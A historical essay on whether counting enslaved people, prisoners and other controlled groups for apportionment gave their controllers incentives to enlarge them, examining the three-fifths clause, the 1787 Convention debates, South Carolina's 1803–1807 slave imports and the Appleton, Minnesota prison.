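# Whether Counting Controlled Populations Gave Their Controllers Incentives to Enlarge Them

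## How a count can reward the people who control the counted

Governments use census counts to share out some things by population, mainly seats in a legislature and public money. Some censuses and electorates have included people under someone else's control, such as slaves, prisoners, and tenants afraid to defy their landlords. The seats or money could then go to whoever controlled these people, which may have given the controllers a reason to increase their number. It is harder to show that anyone acted on this incentive than to show that it existed.

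The first United States census, in 1790, found 747,610 people in Virginia, 292,627 of them enslaved, according to the table in *U.S. Population*. Enslaved people could not vote, but Congress counted three-fifths of them, as the Constitution required, when it apportioned the House of Representatives. Virginia received 19 seats, the most of any state, according to the U.S. Senate's *Apportionments of Representatives*. It would have received 13 if Congress had counted only its free inhabitants.

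Appleton, a town in western Minnesota, had 1,552 people in 1990. A prison opened there in 1992, the 2000 census counted the inmates as residents, and the official population rose to 2,871. Rule's *Progress Slow, but Present in Appleton* reports that the prison closed in 2010 and the figure fell to 1,412.

Virginia's planters had reason to hold slaves even if doing so gained them no seats in the House of Representatives, and Appleton had reason to want a prison for the jobs. The size of the reward from a count therefore does not prove motive. Here, a controller is the person, firm, town or state that decides where the members of a group live, how many there are, or how they vote. The counted group is the people whose inclusion in a count or electorate benefits their controller. Representational credit is the seats, votes or voting weight that a place or person gains from their inclusion. Private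 return is what the controller earns from the group apart from any count, such as labour, rent, wages or fees. Money that a government distributes by population depends on the count, as seats do.

### Five responses

A controller who stands to gain from a count can respond in five ways:

- add people, by importing them or by having more of them born;
- move people from a place where they count for someone else to a place where they count for the controller;
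- redraw a boundary so that it takes in people who already live outside it, as a town does by annexation;
- overstate the number;
- resist release, whether release means emancipation, parole or the closing of a prison.

A controlled group grows only when people are added to it. Moving a convict from a city to a rural prison raises the prison town's total and lowers the city's, and annexation moves nobody. Resisting release keeps a group from shrinking, which can look much like growth over a few generations.

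Each response leaves different evidence. Ships' records and birth rates are evidence about adding people; transfers and the siting of prisons, about moving them; dated town ordinances, about changing boundaries; and votes on emancipation or sentencing bills, about releasing people. Overstatement can be detected only by comparison with an independent tally, which early American politicians did not have. When Virginia demanded extra votes in the Continental Congress of 1774 because of its population, John Adams wrote in his diary that the colonies could not trust one another's figures and would need proof from records. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Population and Constitution-Making, 1774–1792* (2022) quotes the remark and adds that the delegates of 1787 were no better informed and used estimates to apportion seats in the first House.

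### Apportionment and the census

Apportionment is the division of legislative seats among states or districts by population. Congress did not use it before the Constitution of 1787. Each state had one vote, so a state gained no votes by having more inhabitants. The three-fifths fraction came from a dispute over money in 1783, when Congress proposed to divide its expenses among the states by population. Northern and southern states compromised on counting three-fifths of the slaves. Under that proposal, a larger count would have raised a state's share of the expenses. The Constitution applied the same fraction to House seats and to direct taxes, which were federal taxes divided among the states by the same count. In principle, each added person therefore brought a state both some power and some tax liability.

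The Constitution also required a new census every ten years, with a new apportionment after each. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, southern delegates secured that requirement over the objections of most northern ones because they were convinced that the South and Southwest would grow faster than the North. The recount matters for incentives because a state that imported or attracted people would have gained no seats if the 1787 apportionment of 65 seats had been permanent.

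Where a person counts depends on the usual-residence rule, which dates from the Census Act of 1790. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Perspective* defines usual residence as the place where someone "lives and sleeps most of the time", which for a prisoner is the prison. How much a person counts is a separate choice, which Congress, the courts and the states have changed more than once. A slave counted as three-fifths of a person until the Fourteenth Amendment removed the fraction in 1868. American Indians "not taxed" counted as zero until the government stopped using that category in 1940. Noncitizens have counted in full. In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed leaving those without green cards out of the 2030 figures that set House seats, according to WQCS's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census that would reshape voting maps* (2026). The proposal would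 still count prisoners at the prison, according to Kajstura's *The Census Bureau proposes a major rewrite of residence criteria* (2026), written for a group that campaigns against the practice.

### What one more person is worth

The arithmetic is short:

seats gained ≈ *w* × *n* ÷ *D*

*w* is the weight per person, *n* is the number of people added and *D* is the number of persons per seat. Congress set *D* at 33,000 after the 1790 census, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Apportionment Legislation 1790*. At a weight of three-fifths, one seat therefore required 55,000 enslaved people (33,000 ÷ 0.6).

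For Virginia, the formula gives 175,576 weighted persons (three-fifths of 292,627) divided by 33,000, or 5.3 seats. The state actually gained six because, until 1830, Congress dropped every fraction when it assigned seats. Virginia's free population alone came to 13.8 seats' worth, which was rounded down to 13, and its full weighted population came to 19.1, which was rounded down to 19.

Rounding could matter more than the number of enslaved people. In 1790, counting Kentucky's 12,430 enslaved people raised its share from 1.86 seats to 2.08 before rounding down, which gained it a seat, while counting New Jersey's 11,423 raised its share from 5.23 to 5.44 and added none. A state just short of a threshold could gain a seat from a few thousand enslaved people, but nobody could know before a census where the thresholds would fall, so the average of one seat per 55,000 is the fair estimate for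 planning.

Because *D* was fixed in advance, those extra seats enlarged the House without taking members from any other state's delegation. On the 1790 figures, the House had 105 members, where a count of free people alone would have produced 90. The other states did lose share, as Virginia held 18.1 per cent of the House instead of 14.4 per cent. Virginia also gained influence over the choice of presidents, since each House seat carried a vote in the electoral college. Today the House stays at 435 members, so one state's gain is another's loss. The average district after the 2020 census had 761,169 people (U.S. Census Bureau, 2021), so a prison town is far too small to gain a House seat. Counting prisoners makes a difference in smaller bodies such as county boards and town councils, where *D* may be a few thousand or less.

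The credit for each enslaved person also shrank as the country grew. The persons-per-seat figures below through 1840 come from the U.S. Senate. Congress then began setting the size of the House in advance, so the last two rows use the averages in *Population Base for Apportionment and the Number of Representatives Apportioned*, a Census Bureau table.

| Census | Persons per seat | Enslaved people per seat |
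|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 33,000 | 55,000 |
| 1800 | 33,000 | 55,000 |
| 1810 | 35,000 | 58,000 |
| 1820 | 40,000 | 67,000 |
| 1830 | 47,700 | 79,500 |
| 1840 | 70,680 | 118,000 |
| 1850 | 93,020 | 155,000 |
| 1860 | 122,614 | 204,000 |

By the last census before the Civil War, an additional slave added roughly a quarter as much to a state's number of House seats as in 1790, and each seat was a smaller share of a House that had more than doubled in size.

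Under the three-fifths clause, a free settler added more to a state's count than a slave did, so three free families added as much as five enslaved families of the same size. Emancipation would also have raised a state's count if the freed people stayed, because free Black inhabitants counted as whole persons. With its slaves counted that way, Virginia in 1790 would have had 22 seats, three more than it got. The clause gave slaveholding states more weight than a rule that left slaves out altogether, but it gave them no reason, as far as seats went, to prefer a resident slave to a resident freedman. By contrast, a released prisoner usually leaves, so the prison town loses a whole person from its count.

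### Who pays and who collects

So far this section has treated the state as the controller, but planters, not states, bought most slaves. A planter who bought one person paid the whole price, while every voter in the state shared any resulting gain in representation. Economists call this a free-rider problem. People have little reason to pay for a benefit they would receive anyway.

Suppose a buyer faces a price *p* and expects a private return *r*. The credit is worth *c* in total to everyone who shares it, and the buyer's share is *s*. He gains from the purchase if *r* + *sc* is greater than *p*. If *r* alone exceeds *p*, he would buy without the credit, so the credit changes his decision only when *r* falls short of *p* by less than *sc*.

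South Carolina had 35,576 free white males aged sixteen or over in 1790, a rough stand-in for its voters. If they had together valued one more House seat at $1 million, a figure chosen for illustration and surely too high for the time, one additional slave would have been worth a 55,000th of that, or about $18. The buyer's share would have been about a twentieth of a cent. No plausible value for a seat would have given a buyer a meaningful incentive. *Garrison's Constitution* (Finkelman 2000) quotes William Paterson of New Jersey, who asked in 1787 whether a Virginian had votes in proportion to his slaves. He was objecting to counting slaves for representation in the national legislature. A Virginian did not get more votes for owning more slaves, which also explains why the count gave an individual buyer so little incentive.

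The difficulty is smaller when one body decides for everyone who shares the credit. A state legislature that opened or closed its ports to slave ships decided for all its voters, so *s* was close to one, though most legislators probably also considered planters' private returns. A landlord who could direct his tenants' votes did not have to share them with his neighbours.

Appleton is the clearest case of a single controller collecting the whole reward. The town government built the prison, and any money tied to the town's official population went to the town. *Big house on the prairie* (Clement, 2002) reports that state officials in Minnesota estimated the census directed $200 to $300 a year in federal funds per resident. If the town received all of that for the 1,319 people it added between 1990 and 2000, the count was worth about $264,000 to $396,000 a year, a substantial sum for a small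 town. But the prison also came to employ more than 350 people, and a town that wanted the wages would have built it regardless of the census.

### Telling credit from private return

Four tests can help to separate the two motives, and none of them is decisive alone.

One kind of evidence is what controllers said they wanted, preferably before the event and to each other. An opponent's accusation shows that people at the time could see the incentive, but not that anyone acted on it, and controllers who did act on it had reason to keep quiet. Small facts can be better evidence than statements. Appleton's city manager, Bob Thompson, had tried to attract a casino and a furniture manufacturer before he thought of a prison, according to an account published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Neither would have added inmates to the census count, which suggests that he was looking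 for an employer.

Timing also helps distinguish the motives. Added people increase representation only after a census, and the gain lasts about a decade. A slave who landed in 1791 added nothing to a state's representation until the reapportionment of 1802. Controllers seeking representation would therefore be expected to add people faster before a census and slow down after it, while those seeking labour or fees would follow prices and demand. Appleton opened its prison two years after one census and eight before the next, which was poor timing if the aim was to raise its count.

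The third test compares the credit with the private return, using the controller's own share rather than the total. Where the private return is many times larger, the credit can have changed only marginal decisions. The test is weaker in politics, because people do not value power the way they value labour, and a legislature close to losing its majority may value a single seat very highly.

The most informative test is to compare what controllers did before and after the credit began or ended. If a group grew as fast before the credit began as it did afterward, the credit is not needed to explain the growth. But other conditions usually change at the same time. Slavery ended three years before the Fourteenth Amendment abolished the three-fifths fraction, so nobody can observe how slaveholders would have behaved without it.

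Appleton may yet provide a cleaner test. States Newsroom's *Appleton area could lose more than $800,000 per year in revenue* (2026) reports that in August 2026 CoreCivic announced the sale of its empty prison there to the Department of Homeland Security, which will use it to detain immigrants. The company expects 525 jobs. If the administration's census proposal takes effect, the 2030 census will leave out detainees without green cards, and the town will have the jobs but much less of the counted population.

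## The warning of 1787 that counting slaves would encourage importing them

Eleven years before the Constitution, Americans were already arguing that a count could enlarge the counted group. In the summer of 1776 the Continental Congress debated a draft that would have divided its expenses among the colonies by total population, including slaves. Samuel Chase of Maryland moved to count only white inhabitants, and Benjamin Harrison of Virginia proposed counting two slaves as one freeman. Thomas Jefferson's notes, which appear in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 2, Clause 3*, record that James Wilson of Pennsylvania objected. He thought that a lighter tax on slaves would reward whoever imported them, and that Congress had a duty to discourage importation. Congress was also debating how the colonies should vote, and Benjamin Rush, also of Pennsylvania, wanted votes in proportion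 to free inhabitants. He said this would induce the colonies "to discourage slavery & to encourage the increase of their free inhabitants".

Wilson and Rush applied the same idea to taxes and votes. They reasoned that a colony would want fewer slaves if each one cost it money and more if each one brought it votes. Seven northern states defeated the proposal to leave slaves out of the tax count. Congress later settled on one vote per state and divided expenses by the value of land, so neither man's prediction was tested.

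### What the delegates wanted in 1783 and in 1787

The land valuation proved impractical, and in 1783 Congress returned to counting people. A bigger count could then only cost a state money. On 28 March delegates proposed ratios in turn, and *Elliot's Debates, Volume 5* names most of those delegates. "Four to three" meant that four slaves would count as three freemen. Oliver Wolcott of Connecticut and the Massachusetts delegates Higginson, Holten and Osgood wanted four to three, or 75 per cent. Daniel Carroll of Maryland wanted four to one. John Rutledge of South Carolina would accept two to one, but thought three to one more just. James Madison of Virginia then proposed five to three as a proof of his "liberality". Congress adopted the ratio, struck it out the same day, and put it back on 1 April by eight states to one, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's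 *Amendment to Share Expenses According to Population* (2024).

Four years later, the Constitutional Convention considered using the same fraction to apportion seats, and several states changed sides. Madison's notes of the July debates appear in Teaching American History's *Debates in the Constitutional Convention*.

| State | 1783, when the count would set taxes | July 1787, when the count would set seats |
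|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | Rutledge preferred one-third and would accept one-half | Voted twice to count slaves in full |
| Massachusetts | Three delegates wanted three-quarters | Voted against a full count and against three-fifths |
| Virginia | Madison proposed three-fifths | Voted for three-fifths and against a full count |
| Maryland | Carroll wanted one-quarter | Voted against a full count and against three-fifths |

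Arguments about how productive slaves were changed along with the fractions. In 1783 the delegates who wanted a low ratio said that slaves had no interest in their work and did as little of it as possible. In 1787 Pierce Butler of South Carolina insisted that a slave there was as productive as a freeman in Massachusetts. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts, who had chaired the revenue committee of 1783, pointed out the inconsistency on 11 July. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina answered that the eastern states had been just as inconsistent, because they had argued that slaves were equal when taxes were at stake. He and Gorham both supported three-fifths.

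Delegates from South Carolina and Massachusetts clearly understood how counting slaves would affect their states and argued for their states' interests, though Virginia and Maryland were exceptions to this pattern. But the quarrel was over how much each slave should count, and no state is known to have bought, freed or moved anyone because of it. Delegates could argue for a different fraction without spending anything, while planters had to pay a great deal for a slave. The amendment of 1783 could not have discouraged anyone from importing slaves, because New Hampshire and Rhode Island did not ratify it and it never took effect.

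### The warnings of July and August

Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania gave the Convention its first direct warning on 11 July, when he said he could never agree to encourage the slave trade by granting representation for slaves. The next day he moved that taxation should follow representation, then narrowed the motion to direct taxes. Wilson, who in June had first proposed the three-fifths rule for seats, thought people would take less offence at counting slaves if they entered the Constitution through the rule for taxes and representation followed from that.

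The warning became more pressing in August, when a drafting committee proposed counting slaves in allotting seats while forbidding Congress to tax exports, or to tax or prohibit the importation of slaves. On 8 August Rufus King of Massachusetts objected to the combination. He had hoped that the Convention would at least set a time limit on the trade, and he "never could agree to let them be imported without limitation" and then have them represented. He would accept either leaving slaves out of the count or letting Congress tax the exports they produced.

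Morris went further the same day and moved to count only free inhabitants. Under the draft, he said, a Georgian or South Carolinian who went to Africa and carried people into bondage would have more votes than a citizen of Pennsylvania or New Jersey who abhorred the practice. The southern states would be "encouraged to it, by an assurance of having their votes" increased in proportion. Morris expected no help from direct taxes, because he thought the national government could not collect money from people scattered over so large a country. He said it would rely on duties and excises, which would fall more heavily on the North. The motion failed.

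An importer of slaves would have shared the added votes with every other voter in his state, though Morris spoke as if the importer alone would gain them. This weakens Morris's claim about the man who sails to Africa, but not his claim about a state legislature deciding whether to admit the ships.

Luther Martin of Maryland directed the argument at legislatures on 21 August, when he moved to let Congress tax or prohibit the importation of slaves. He said the draft would leave "an encouragement to this traffic" because five slaves would count as three freemen. He added that slaves weakened the states that held them, which the other states would have to defend, and that the clause was dishonourable to the American character. Martin owned six people and Rutledge owned dozens, according to the National Park Service's *August 21, 1787*.

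Rutledge replied that he did not see how the section could encourage importation. He was right in a narrow sense, because the section left each state as free to import slaves as before. But Martin thought the encouragement came from the rule for seats, in a different article, and he complained that Congress would have no power to counteract it. Rutledge did not address that. He said that interest alone governed nations, that the question was whether the southern states would join the Union at all, and that northern shippers would profit by carrying the goods that a larger number of slaves produced.

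The debate on the slave trade took up much of the next day, 22 August, and is printed in Teaching American History's *Constitutional Convention*. No speaker that day returned to the point about seats. The delegates argued about labour, prices, morals and whether the lower South would walk out. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina said that his state and Georgia could not do without slaves, while Virginia would gain from a ban because it had more slaves than it wanted and their value would rise. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut said that raising slaves was cheaper than importing them in Virginia and Maryland, but that the "sickly rice swamps" needed foreign supplies. Wilson complained that the draft put "a bounty" on slaves, by which he meant that they would be the only import exempt from duty.

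These remarks allow a comparison between Virginia and South Carolina that Martin did not make. An imported slave would add as much to one state's count as to the other's, yet Virginia had banned imports in 1778 and South Carolina's delegates refused to join a Union that could ban them. The states differed in their private return from the trade, since Virginia had a surplus of slaves to sell and South Carolina had swamps to clear. This comparison is the best evidence from the Convention that the demand for the trade came from a need for labour rather than a desire for seats. It is not conclusive, because southern delegates had a reason to avoid mentioning seats in front of northerners who already resented the count. That reason had not stopped South Carolina from openly asking for a full count twice in July, however.

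### The bargain over 1808

The Convention sent the dispute to a committee with one member from each state, including Martin, King, Madison and Pinckney. It also sent the committee the draft's requirement of a two-thirds vote in each house for laws regulating shipping, a rule that New England's shipowners wanted removed. Teaching American History's *CC Day 67* records Morris saying openly that these subjects might "form a bargain among the Northern and Southern States".

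According to Concordia University Irvine, the committee proposed barring Congress from stopping the slave trade before 1800, but letting it tax imported slaves at up to the average rate on other imports. On 25 August Pinckney moved to change 1800 to 1808, and Gorham seconded him. Madison objected that twenty years would "produce all the mischief that can be apprehended" from the trade. The motion passed by seven states to four. New Hampshire, Massachusetts, Connecticut, Maryland, the Carolinas and Georgia voted for it, and New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Virginia voted against it.

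The final clause capped the duty at ten dollars a person, and Article V of the Constitution barred amending it before 1808. Diamond (1989), in *No Call to Glory*, describes Justice Thurgood Marshall's account, in which the North accepted the slave trade in return for southern support for the power to regulate commerce.

The three New England states voted for the extra eight years, which does not fit well with a strong fear that the South would gain seats by importing slaves. Any seat that South Carolina gained this way would have reduced New England's share of the House, and two censuses, in 1790 and 1800, would take place before Congress could act. Either the three states thought the effect on seats would be small, or they cared more about shipping. King had at least won the time limit he asked for on 8 August.

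### Whether direct taxes balanced the incentive

*The Federalist 54*, published in a New York newspaper in February 1788, defended using a single count to set both seats and taxes. It was signed Publius, a name Alexander Hamilton, Madison and John Jay shared, and Madison probably wrote it. It argued that states would have an interest in exaggerating their populations if the count set only seats, and in understating them if it set only taxes. It expected that with both at stake, the opposing interests would "controul and ballance each other".

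Publius wanted an accurate census and feared that states would misstate their populations. He did not claim that the tax would stop them from acquiring more people. Martin did make that claim in *Genuine Information V*, his January 1788 report to the Maryland legislature. He reported an objection raised in the Convention that counting slaves for taxes tended to discourage slavery, while counting them for seats made it "the interest of the States to continue that infamous traffic". On that reasoning, Publius's balance could have discouraged importation as well as false returns, provided that Congress levied enough in direct taxes.

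Congress levied them under acts of 1798, 1813, 1815, 1816 and 1861. Each act fixed a total and divided it among the states by their three-fifths count, so the cost to a state of one more slave can be estimated:

extra tax ≈ 0.6 × *T* ÷ *P*

*T* is the total levy and *P* is the national population, counting three-fifths of the slaves. *P* was about 3.65 million for the tax of 1798, 6.65 million for the taxes of 1813 to 1816, and 29.9 million for that of 1861.

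| Act | Total levy | Census used | Cost of one more slave to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1798 | $2 million | 1790 | 33 cents |
| 1813 | $3 million | 1810 | 27 cents |
| 1815 | $6 million | 1810 | 54 cents |
| 1816 | $3 million | 1810 | 27 cents |
| 1861 | $20 million | 1860 | 40 cents |

From 1789 to 1860, counting one more slave in every census would have cost a state a total of about $1.41 in direct taxes. Congress levied no direct tax in the first nine years of the new government, and none between 1816 and 1861. By August 1861, when it passed the last of the five direct tax acts, eleven slave states had left the Union.

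States held the extra seats, by contrast, in every Congress. The 55,000 additional slaves who brought a state one more seat in the 1790s would have added about $18,000 to its share of the 1798 tax, which it paid once. Any state legislature that valued a seat in Congress would have found that a small price. As Morris had forecast, the government relied on duties for most of the period before the Civil War.

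The 1798 act charged owners 50 cents for each slave between the ages of twelve and fifty. A planter paid that tax himself, while his share of any added representation was worth a fraction of a cent. Both amounts were trivial beside a slave's purchase price, which was in the hundreds of dollars.

The balance was weakest in the case Publius had in mind, where a state invented slaves on paper. The state paid no purchase price for them, so the lie cost it only the expected tax, which in most years was nothing. The only protection was that federal marshals, rather than the states, took the census.

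None of this was certain in 1788, when a state might reasonably have feared heavy direct taxes. But an earlier vote suggests that South Carolina and Georgia expected the extra seats to be worth more than the taxes. On 12 July 1787 Charles Pinckney, a cousin of Charles Cotesworth Pinckney, moved to count slaves in full, and he recommended the idea to the northern states because taxation would "keep pace with representation". South Carolina and Georgia both voted for the motion, so they were prepared to accept two-thirds more direct tax on each slave in return for two-thirds more representation.

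### The warning during ratification

Speakers in the state conventions discussed both the count and the slave trade but seldom connected them. Wilson told the Pennsylvania convention, in a speech quoted in a book LitRes reprints, that Congress could prohibit importation after 1808 and that the ten-dollar duty would meanwhile work as "a partial prohibition". He was sorry he could not get more. Congress never imposed the duty. Wilson had warned in 1776 that counting slaves leniently for taxes would reward importers, and he was now defending a Constitution that counted slaves toward the importers' states' seats in the House.

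Melancton Smith, an opponent of the Constitution in New York's convention, complained that the rule gave privileges to people wicked enough to keep slaves. He objected that the reward was unjust, not that it would increase the number of slaves. In South Carolina, Charles Cotesworth Pinckney reported to the legislature in January 1788 that the delegates had won representation for slave property and twenty years of unrestricted importation. He presented these as separate successes and defended importation by saying that the state's climate and swampy land required slave labour. His audience of slaveholders would have welcomed an argument based on political power, so his reliance on the need for labour is stronger evidence than anything he said to northerners in Philadelphia.

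Martin stated the link most plainly, and he had several reasons to. He left the Convention before it finished and campaigned against the Constitution. Much of his report to the Maryland legislature is about the power of the large states. He calculated that on a fresh count Virginia, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania would have 33 of the 36 members needed for a quorum of the House, and he complained that the final ratio favoured states with room to grow, such as Virginia, North Carolina and Georgia. The charge that the count rewarded slave importers fitted that campaign. Maryland had also already banned imports, so a national ban would have cost its planters little and might have raised the value of the slaves they owned.

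Martin's argument was self-interested, but he was right that a state that imported enough slaves would gain seats. His words are weak evidence of what any state intended, because he opposed the trade and cited no legislator or planter who wanted slaves for the sake of seats. His predictions had mixed results. In *Genuine Information VIII*, he predicted that if the trade lasted until 1808, Congress would probably not prohibit it afterwards, but Congress banned it from the first day of that year. He also warned that states that had stopped importing slaves could repeal their own laws, as South Carolina did in 1803.

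South Carolina's timing does not fit the motive Martin described. Its ports were already closed to the trade while its delegates were insisting on the right to import. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney acknowledged the closure on 22 August, when he said that the state stopped importations occasionally, "as she now does". The legislature kept the ports closed through the censuses of 1790 and 1800, although every African landed in time for either count would have added to the state's claim to seats.

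## South Carolina's reopened slave trade, 1803 to 1807

South Carolina is the best test of Martin's warning because no other state imported Africans on a large scale under the Constitution. It banned the trade in 1787, lifted the ban in December 1803, and imported tens of thousands of people before a federal ban took effect on 1 January 1808. The three-fifths clause was in force for most of the state's ban and did not change in 1803. Something else must have changed the legislature's mind, although its members could still have welcomed the extra representation.

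### Sixteen years with the ports closed

The first ban was part of a debt law. The act of 28 March 1787 regulated "the recovery and payment of debts" and forbade anyone to bring slaves into the state for three years, whether by sea or overland from other states (Butler 2018, *The End of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*). Merchants had resumed importing Africans after the Revolution, and the state's economy seemed close to collapse.

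House seats cannot have influenced that decision, because the Constitutional Convention had not yet met, but they could have influenced the next one. South Carolina ratified the Constitution on 23 May 1788, and on 4 November its legislature replaced the first ban with another that would last until 1793. By then legislators knew that each additional slave would raise the state's count and that Congress could not stop the trade before 1808. Cabot, in *Why may not our country be enriched by that lucrative traffic?*, explains the second ban as an attempt to stop back-country planters, who wanted more labour, from worsening the credit crisis. According to Butler, the legislature renewed this ban six times.

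Fear of revolt gave legislators another reason to renew the ban. In 1791 slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began the revolt that ended slavery there. Several thousand refugees reached American ports during the decade, many of them slaves or free people of colour, and southern officials thought they might encourage revolts. North Carolina banned slave imports in 1794 and Georgia in 1798. If the aim was to gain seats, Georgia's timing was as poor as South Carolina's, because Africans landed in 1798 and 1799 would have counted in the 1800 census.

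For fifteen years, then, worries about debt and revolt outweighed any value South Carolina's legislators placed on a larger count. They may still have valued it a little, and that could have mattered once those worries eased.

### How many people came

Senator Smith of South Carolina later gave Congress the customs returns, which recorded 39,075 Africans landed at Charleston from 1804 through 1807. Du Bois prints the figures in *The Suppression of the African Slave Trade to the United States* (1896) and thinks it highly probable that the true number was much larger. British ships carried just over half of the recorded captives, and Rhode Island merchants brought in nearly 8,000.

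Later estimates are higher. *Slave Trade, African*, an encyclopedia entry, gives more than 55,000 enslaved people for the whole country from 1803 to 1807, the vast majority of them landed in South Carolina. Cabot draws on the historian James McMillin, whose *The Final Victims* (2004) put South Carolina's imports at 67,000. Nearly 33,000 of them arrived in the last year of the trade. Concannon Smith, in *The Black Vomit in Charleston*, gives about 75,000.

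The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Customs officers recorded the people whom importers declared at one port, while historians have added voyages from other public and private records. Historians also have to allow for voyages that left no record. SlaveVoyages, a database of the Atlantic trade, lists 36,000 voyages, but its compilers divided an estimated 12.5 million captives by an average of 304 per ship to infer that about 41,000 took place. Totals of listed voyages are therefore usually lower than estimates of the whole trade.

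Estimates for this period have also risen as historians have found more records. In 1969 Philip Curtin estimated that 92,000 slaves entered the United States between 1783 and 1807, and McMillin raised the figure to 170,000. The South Carolina figure of 39,075 is best read as a minimum.

### What the imports were worth

The 1810 census was the first that could include these people. At 35,000 persons per seat, a state then needed about 58,000 additional slaves to gain one more seat. For three estimates of the imports, the table below shows the number of seats they would have accounted for and what they would have sold for at $300 each, an assumed average for a period when slaves cost hundreds of dollars.

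| Estimate | People landed | Seats if all stayed | Seats if half stayed | Sales at $300 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs returns | 39,075 | 0.67 | 0.33 | $11.7 million |
| McMillin | 67,000 | 1.15 | 0.57 | $20.1 million |
| Concannon Smith | 75,000 | 1.29 | 0.64 | $22.5 million |

Even if every imported slave had survived and stayed in the state, four years of the trade would have gained South Carolina about one House seat. For the added representation from one slave to be worth a $300 purchase price, South Carolinians would have had to value a seat at $17.5 million, more than the roughly $15 million the United States had just paid for Louisiana.

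That comparison exaggerates the private return because it uses sale prices instead of profits. Merchants had to pay for the captives and the voyage, and the planters who bought the captives paid the full price. Much of the merchants' profit also left the state. The customs returns list 202 consignees, the merchants who received the cargoes, of whom only 13 were natives of Charleston, 91 were from Great Britain and 88 were from Rhode Island. But even if South Carolinians gained only $30 from each person landed, the state would have had to value a seat at $1.75 million for the credit to match that gain.

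### How many South Carolina kept

The credit depended on where the captives were living in 1810, and historians disagree about how many had left South Carolina by then. Senator Smith said most went to the western territories, though he had reason to play down how many his state had kept. In February 1806, a House committee reported that traders were taking Africans from Charleston to the Territory of Orleans, which covered the southern part of the Louisiana Purchase.

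Congress had barred the foreign slave trade to Orleans in 1804, but an act of 1805 let traders bring slaves there from other parts of the United States. Concannon Smith describes how traders used Charleston to get around the 1804 ban. A ship bound for New Orleans would anchor near a newly arrived slave ship, and its captain would go aboard, choose captives and sail on with them, many without ever having landed in South Carolina.

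Cabot puts this coastal trade at only about 2,000 people and says Carolina cotton planters bought the large majority of the captives. Butler says some merchants held their last captives well into 1808, hoping for higher prices, and that almost all of these captives had moved west by the end of that year. Some of the disagreement may be about when people moved, since a planter could buy slaves in Charleston and later sell them or take them west.

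Captives who left South Carolina before the 1810 census did not count toward its House seats. Those taken to Georgia counted toward Georgia's seats, and those taken to the Mississippi or Orleans territories counted toward no state's, because territories had none. A legislature that wanted more seats would have tried to keep the captives in the state, but merchants sold them wherever the price was best.

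The 1810 census allows a rough check on whether the trade gained South Carolina a seat. The state had 218,750 free inhabitants and 196,365 slaves, or 336,569 weighted persons, enough for 9.6 seats. It received nine, and would have received eight with about 36,000 fewer slaves. If the customs figure is right, 92 per cent of the people landed would have had to survive and remain in the state for the trade to have gained it a seat. If McMillin's figure is right, 54 per cent would have been enough.

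Either seems unlikely given how the enslaved population grew. It rose by 39,057, or 36 per cent, between 1790 and 1800, when the ports were closed, and by 50,214, or 34 per cent, between 1800 and 1810. If the trade had added 36,000 people by 1810, births and all other movement would have added only about 14,000, or 10 per cent. That could have happened if planters took many of their existing slaves west in those years. Otherwise, the trade probably gained South Carolina no seat.

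Legislators could not have known this in 1803, when the next census was more than six years away, but they could have foreseen that any gain would come late. The House that met under the 1810 census first sat in 1813, more than nine years after the vote to reopen the ports, while planters could put a captive landed in 1804 to work in the fields that year.

### Why the legislature reopened the trade

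Du Bois attributes the repeal of 17 December 1803 to smuggling on a scale that the state could not stop, the near certainty that Congress would ban the trade in 1808, and the purchase of Louisiana, which promised a large new demand for slaves.

The claim about smuggling comes mainly from Lowndes, a South Carolina congressman, who explained the repeal to the House in February 1804. He said that people had "completely evaded" the ban and that in the last year or two nearly as many Africans had entered as would have come if the trade had been legal. Mitchell of New York told the House that, by one calculation, smugglers had brought 20,000 people into Georgia and South Carolina in twelve months. Lowndes was trying to protect his state from a federal tax on imported slaves, so it helped him to say that the repeal had changed little. If he was right, the repeal could not have added much to the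 state's count. But the rush of arrivals before 1808 suggests that the ban had been keeping many people out.

Cotton explains more of the decision to reopen the trade. The cotton gin, which spread in the 1790s, made the crop profitable in the upcountry, the inland part of the state, and farmers there wanted slaves. Concannon Smith cites estimates that the upcountry's population rose from 111,000 to 167,000 between 1790 and 1800, while the lowcountry's, near the coast, did not change. Upcountry settlers bought slaves illegally through Georgia until Georgia also banned imports in 1798. Before 1801 the state legislature held no roll-call votes on reopening the trade because so few members supported it. By 1802 the upcountry members thought they might win.

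Many lowcountry planters had the opposite interest. They already owned large numbers of slaves, whose value would fall if imports increased, and rice prices were declining slightly. This division between slave owners and would-be buyers is what one would expect if legislators were thinking about private returns. If they had been thinking mainly about House seats, the two regions would have had less reason to disagree, because the whole state would have shared the gain.

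Some lowcountry men stood to profit from upcountry cotton, and David Ramsay of Charleston is a well-documented example. He was president of the Medical Society of South Carolina, which by August 1802 was telling officials that ships did not need to be quarantined for yellow fever. Concannon Smith argues that this advice made the slave trade easier. Ramsay had invested his wife's $25,000 inheritance in a canal meant to carry upcountry produce to Charleston, and he had inherited seven thousand acres of cotton land in Georgia. Concannon Smith admits that nothing proves these interests shaped the medical advice, but they show the entirely private gains a politically connected Charlestonian could make from more slaves.

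Shugerman (2002), in *The Louisiana purchase and South Carolina's reopening of the slave trade*, makes the strongest case for a political motive. He argues that the Louisiana Purchase led the state to reopen the trade, and that its politicians gave up their immediate financial and electoral interests for more distant benefits to their section of the country. Lowcountry Carolinians, he writes in a passage quoted by Concannon Smith, were willing to do this to "lay the foundations for a stable, thriving slave system in the west". Concannon Smith interprets the aim as spreading southern political power.

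This is close to Martin's warning, since it has politicians importing slaves to gain power, but they would have gained it in a different way. Shugerman's abstract does not mention House seats, and none of the accounts of the repeal by Du Bois, Cabot, Butler or Concannon Smith quotes a legislator who mentioned them. A new slave state in the west would have had two senators however many slaves it held, as well as its own representatives. South Carolina would have had to send people away to help create such a state, which would have lowered its own count.

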